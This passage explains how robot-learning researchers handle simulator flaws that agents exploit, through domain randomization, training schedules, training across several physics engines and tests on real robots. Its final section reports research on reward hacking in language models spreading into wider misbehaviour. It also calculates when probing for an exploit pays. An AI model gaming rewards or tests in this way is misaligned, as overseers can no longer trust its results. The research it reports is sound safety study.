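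In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI's robotics team used a schedule that gradually widened the range of physical conditions in which a simulated hand had to turn a block. To test whether new policies could skip the schedule, the team trained them from scratch on the ranges it had reached at four different points. All of them learned more slowly than a policy that went through the schedule, and wider ranges took longer to learn. A new agent therefore learns fastest if it goes through the schedule again.

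A new task weakens the case for repair somewhat. A fix in the contact solver still applies, but closing a gap in one scene helps only the tasks that use that scene, and the new task may take the robot into parts of the simulator that nobody has tested. Designers usually have to redo a schedule, because they must decide again what counts as an easy version of the task and what counts as success. DexMachina reports no benefit from ManipTrans's schedule in its own set-up, although both systems train robot hands.

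### Making a flaw unreliable

Designers can also leave a flaw in the simulator but keep agents from exploiting it reliably. Domain randomization changes the simulator's settings from one episode to the next, so a trick that depends on one particular value works only in some episodes. This approach falls between repair and scheduling. The designer has to know roughly which parts of the simulation are wrong, but not how to correct them.

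Jakobi (1997) used a form of domain randomization before it had that name. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* divides a simulation into a part that models the real features the robot needs for its task and a part that exists only because the program has to return some value. Jakobi varied the real features slightly between trials, so that a controller had to tolerate small inaccuracies, and varied the artificial ones so much that a controller could succeed consistently only by ignoring them.

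He tested this on the Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres wide. The robot had to drive down a corridor, notice a light on one side, and turn to that side at a T-junction. The simulation had no junction, only two straight corridors. When the robot reached the end of the first, the program rotated it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of the second. This left an unbroken wall behind the robot where a real maze would have an opening, so a controller that steered by that wall would have failed there.

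Jakobi left the opening unmodelled and made the sensors return high values in some trials, low values in others and random values in the rest whenever they faced that stretch of wall. He also varied the width and length of the corridors, the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit section. The evolved controller, a network of ten simulated neurons, then made the correct turn in all 60 trials on a real robot. A third of those trials were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

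Agents can also exploit random variation. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and his colleagues had added more noise to every simulated trial than the real robot experienced. Controllers evolved to use the noise and failed on the real robot. Jakobi concluded that the amount of noise must also change between trials, since an agent can rely on anything present in every trial.

He thought the hardest part was identifying the artificial features, because many are subtle by-products of programming. With RoboTwin's flying can, a designer could easily have randomized the can's mass, which would have been the wrong thing to vary because PhysX threw a heavy can almost as often as a light one. If the designer varies too much, no controller learns the task at all.

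Suppose the intended behaviour scores 10 points per episode, while an exploit scores 20 in a fraction q of episodes and nothing in the others. A policy that always uses the exploit averages 20q points, so it beats the intended behaviour only if the exploit works more than half the time.

A policy with memory can do better. It can try the exploit at the start of each episode and go back to the intended behaviour if the exploit fails. If the attempt costs k points, this policy averages

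20·q + 10·(1 − q) − k = 10 + 10·q − k

which is more than 10 whenever 10·q is greater than k. If trying costs one point, the exploit pays even when it works in only slightly more than one episode in ten. Randomization therefore gives much weaker protection when the agent can find out cheaply which conditions it is in.

### OpenAI's automatic schedule

OpenAI's robotics team used automatic domain randomization to decide how widely each setting should vary, instead of choosing by hand. The method is a training schedule as well as a form of randomization. Training starts in a single simulated world, based on measurements of the real robot. Each setting, such as friction, gravity or the size of the cube, has a lower and an upper limit, which are equal at first.

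From time to time, the program picks one setting, fixes it at one of its limits, and draws the others at random from their current ranges. It records how many goals the policy reaches with these settings. Once it has enough results for that limit, it compares their average with two thresholds. It moves the limit outwards by a fixed step if the average is above the higher threshold, and back in if the average is below the lower one. The range grows only as fast as the policy learns to cope with it. By the end of training for the Rubik's cube, gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared and the cube's mass between 36 and 158 grams.

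The team measured the overall breadth of the randomization as

H = (1/d) · Σ log(upper limit − lower limit)

summed over all d settings. A higher H means that the policy trains in a wider variety of worlds.

To compare methods, OpenAI had the hand turn a block to one target position after another and counted consecutive successes, up to 50. Each policy got 500 trials in simulation and 10 on the real hand.

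| How the team set the ranges | Training time | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatically | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatically | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, with more computing power | longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two policies that trained for 13.8 days used the same computing power and did about equally well in simulation, but on the real hand the one trained with the automatic method averaged about five times as many successes. Ten trials is a small sample, and the automatic method's average has a standard error of 3.6 successes, but the difference is too large for chance alone to explain.

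On the Rubik's cube, the best policy completed an average of 26.8 of the 43 moves needed for a difficult scramble and finished all 43 in two of ten trials. A policy with ranges set by hand averaged 1.8 moves.

Repairing the simulation also contributed to these results. Before training, the team added missing tendons to the simulated fingers and calibrated the hand's movements against the real one, which improved performance significantly. The team modelled the cube only roughly and relied on randomization for the rest.

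The method protects poorly against exploits at the start, because the agent first learns in a single, unchanging world, where a flaw that depends on exact values works every time. Widening the ranges should later discourage reliance on such a flaw, because the policy would do badly at the new limits and the program would stop expanding them. But exploits count as successes toward these thresholds, as they do with other gates, so an exploit that works across the whole range would pass every check.

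The policies also used their memory to infer their physical conditions. OpenAI trained a small second network to read the policy's memory. After a few seconds of play, this network predicted with over 80% accuracy whether the simulated cube was larger or smaller than average. Greater variety in training taught the policy to identify its conditions rather than ignore the differences. On the block task, the second network's accuracy rose from 68% for the policy with the narrowest ranges to 83% for one with much wider ranges.

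That ability probably helped on the real hand, whose properties the policy had to discover as it went. A policy could also use it to find out whether an exploit works in the current episode. OpenAI didn't look for exploits of this kind, so nobody knows whether any of its policies did this.

### Moving a policy to another engine

Changing an engine's settings doesn't change its equations. If the contact solver releases too much energy when it separates two overlapping bodies, varying friction and gravity doesn't change the solver. A policy can therefore work under every setting of one engine and still fail in another.

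Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, measured how often this happens. They took five standard tasks available in more than one engine, trained policies in each version and tested them in the others. They repeated every combination of task, engine and algorithm with 100 random seeds.

Most policies did much worse in the engine they weren't trained in. In one task, a cart had to keep a pole upright, for a maximum score of 200. Policies trained in Bullet with the soft actor-critic algorithm averaged 153 in Bullet but 2.4 in MuJoCo. Policies trained in MuJoCo with the same algorithm averaged 199 in MuJoCo and 130 in Bullet.

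These failures don't show that the policies had learned exploits. Policies trained in MuJoCo with another algorithm, DDPG, averaged only 17 there but 105 when moved to Bullet, probably because the Bullet version of the task was easier. In the Bullet version of a task with a four-legged walker, most of the inputs were dummy values, so a policy trained on them was unlikely to work in MuJoCo. The results are a useful warning that two versions of a task may differ in much more than their physics.

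In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proposed training a single policy in several engines at once, with each simulated robot staying in one engine. A translation program gives every engine the same description of the robot and matches friction, gravity and motor settings as closely as possible. The remaining differences are mostly in how the engines calculate motion and contact. If an exploit works in only one of three engines, the policy gets the extra reward from it in only some of the episodes.

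The team trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to imitate recorded human movements, using Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis. It then tested the policies in MuJoCo, which it had not used for training. An attempt failed if the average position error of the robot's body parts ever exceeded half a metre.

The most striking result is for a single motion, which the team calls Kobe. Policies trained with randomized settings in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim alone succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo, as did a policy trained in both. Adding Genesis as a third training simulator raised the success rate to 100%.

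The results for all 14 motions are much less dramatic. None of these policies trained with randomized settings. An asterisk marks an engine used in training.

| Training engines | Success in Isaac Gym | Success in Isaac Sim | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 12.1% |
| Isaac Gym | 100%* | 32.1% | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | 95.7%* | 3.6% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40.0% | 100%* | 10.0% |
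| All three | 92.9%* | 100%* | about 56% |

The last figure follows from the improvements that Lei and colleagues report over each single engine. They emphasize the gain of 52.8 percentage points over Isaac Sim, by far the weakest of the three engines, but the gain over Isaac Gym was only 6.4 points.

The published rates are all consistent with ten attempts at each of the 14 motions. If the team tested that way, the three-engine policies succeeded 79 times out of 140 and the Isaac Gym policies 70 times. Chance could easily produce a difference of nine successes. A single motion improving from one success in ten to ten in ten would also account for the whole difference, so the other 13 motions may have had no net gain. The Kobe result shows that a third engine can make a large difference, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much difference a team should expect.

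The other columns give somewhat better support for training in more engines, which often helps but not always. Policies trained in both Isaac Sim and Genesis succeeded in 40% of attempts in Isaac Gym, an engine they had not trained in, compared with 14.3% and 4.3% for policies trained in only one of the two. In MuJoCo, however, policies trained in both did slightly worse than those trained in Genesis alone.

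The choice of engines to combine also matters. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim come from NVIDIA and, as far as is generally known, both run on PhysX, which may be why combining them did not improve results on the Kobe motion in MuJoCo. Genesis follows MuJoCo's conventions for contact, so adding it may have helped partly because it resembled the test engine. But resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because policies trained in Genesis alone succeeded in MuJoCo only 12.1% of the time.

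Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that training on a mixture of engines brings the simulation closer to reality than any single engine does. The proof assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than each engine alone. This is plausible when the engines err in different directions, for example when one makes contact too soft and another too stiff. If they all make contact too soft, no mixture will correct the error.

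Training in the engines one after another, as a schedule would, worked poorly. In tests on five motions, it raised success in an unfamiliar engine by only 3.5 percentage points for Isaac Sim and 4.9 for Genesis, and lowered it for Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. Policies trained in three engines in sequence also did worse than those trained in two when tested in some of the engines they had already trained in. The team attributes this to forgetting, in which training in a new engine overwrites what the policy learned in the last one. A policy trained first in a clean engine and last in a flawed one may forget what it learned in the clean one in the same way.

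Training in all engines at once avoids the forgetting but takes longer. A round of training took 2.1 seconds with Isaac Gym alone and 5.0 seconds with all three engines, because each round had to wait for Genesis, the slowest.

### What a test in a second engine shows

A team that trains in only one engine can still test the finished policy in another. The test takes few resources and, like a replay with a smaller time step, can expose an exploit that nobody has noticed.

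A failure still needs investigation, because sound policies often fail too, as the 2020 results show. A pass can also mislead, because some exploits work in both engines. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 policies rely on an exploit, and 70% of the sound policies would pass the test. If the two engines have little in common and only 20% of the exploits work in both, 630 sound policies and 20 exploiting ones pass, and the share of exploiting policies falls from 10% to about 3%. But if the engines share most of their faults and 80% of the exploits work in both, 80 exploiting policies pass and their share rises to about 11%, so a pass provides no reassurance.

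Engines that share code can share faults. A policy moved from SAPIEN to another simulator with the same old version of PhysX would have encountered the same false contacts. Faults in the simulated world carry over even more easily, because the team normally rebuilds the same scene in the second engine. If OpenAI had copied the movement rule of its hide-and-seek arena into another engine, box surfing would probably have worked there too.

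The second test may also leave out the physics that matters. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) describes a policy that learned in PhysX to grasp a mug by its handle and then ran in the Newton engine. To keep contact stable in Newton, the researchers replaced the gripper pads and the handle with simplified shapes. Once both pads touched the handle, a standard routine took over and lifted the mug. The policy rarely knocked the mug over as it approached. But the test could not show whether the policy's grip depended on a contact error in PhysX, because Newton used different shapes and the policy didn't do the lifting.

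### On a real robot

A real robot can't share a simulator's faults, so it is the best test, though an expensive one. Both repair and randomization have improved results on real machines. Correcting one constant brought RoboTwin's ranking of models much closer to their ranking on a real robot. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* reports that its policy succeeded more than 90% of the time both on a real excavator and in a second simulator with more accurate soil. A policy trained without the main part of the domain randomization succeeded less than 20% of the time. It had also trained on a schedule of increasingly deep obstacles, so the schedule alone was presumably not enough.

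Lei and colleagues ran their policies on a real G1 and report that all of them worked. They give no success rates and didn't run a policy trained in only one engine for comparison, so the demonstration doesn't show that the additional engines helped.

Randomization can vary only what the simulator includes, and some errors need repair first. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, give the example of an electric motor, whose current i follows

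di/dt = (v − R·i − k·ω)/L

where v is the voltage, R the resistance, ω the motor's speed, k a constant of the motor and L its inductance. The current, and with it the torque, takes time to respond to a change in voltage. Many simulators leave this out and deliver any torque at once. A policy can then learn fast, aggressive corrections that make a real robot unstable. Varying the strength of the simulated motor wouldn't help, because a weak motor that responds instantly is still unrealistic. An engineer has to add the delay, and only then can training vary its length. OpenAI's team did this for its robot hand, adding delays and loose gearing that MuJoCo didn't model and then randomizing both.

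Bao and colleagues recommend combining the two methods for this reason. The engineer first measures the real robot and adjusts the simulator's settings until its predictions match the measurements. The measurements also show how uncertain each setting is, which determines how widely to vary it. Without them, designers mostly choose the ranges by rule of thumb, and may choose ranges too narrow to include the real robot or so wide that the policy becomes overcautious.

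A schedule that widens the ranges gradually lets an agent learn faster than it would with wide ranges from the start, as OpenAI's comparison with fixed ranges showed. But the order of training doesn't make the simulator more realistic. If the last stage rewards a movement that doesn't work in reality, a policy that learns it will fail on the robot, however careful the earlier stages were.

Success on a real robot can also be temporary. An older OpenAI policy once averaged 18.8 successes in a row with the block, but only 4.0 when the team ran it again on updated equipment. Friction changes, motors heat up and parts wear out, so even an accurate simulator gradually loses accuracy. A team that relies on repair has to keep measuring the robot, and one that relies on randomization needs ranges wide enough to cover these changes.

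### Whether a learned exploit spreads

If either the repair or the schedule fails, the team has an agent that has learned an exploit. The damage is limited if the agent uses the exploit only where it learned it. The damage would be much worse if learning one exploit made the agent more likely to look for others.

Language models sometimes show such a spread. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's own training environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's attempt to reproduce this with four openly available models. The models regularly learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One version of a 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved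 in 65% of cases in the Frame Colleague test, but in at most 5.5% in each of the three other tests. The largest model's misbehaviour hardly increased when the prompt described the cheats. Golechha and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that their models may have memorized the three available cheats and that a greater variety might have taught them a more general habit of cheating.

There is much less evidence from physics simulators. Neither the hide-and-seek study nor Bora's work on a simulated humanoid measured whether an agent that had learned one exploit learned others faster. The usual explanation for language models is that a model which does bad things comes to act like a bad character, but this doesn't obviously apply to a network that only moves joints. Exploits are more likely to spread in a narrower way, because the same network controls the robot in every scene. An agent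 that learns to jitter across one floor may well jitter across others, and start a new task by jittering.

An exploit can also pass from one agent to another when engineers reuse old policies. OpenAI rarely trained its hand policies from scratch, because that would have taken weeks or months. To switch to a different network, the team ran the new one in the simulator and trained it to match the old policy's choices. It soon performed almost as well. This method copies whatever the old policy does, so the new network would learn any exploit along with the useful skills. Repairing the engine before the copying starts would at least stop the exploit from earning reward, and further training could then remove it. A schedule designed to keep an untrained agent away from the flaw would come too late, because the new network would already have learned the exploit from the old policy.
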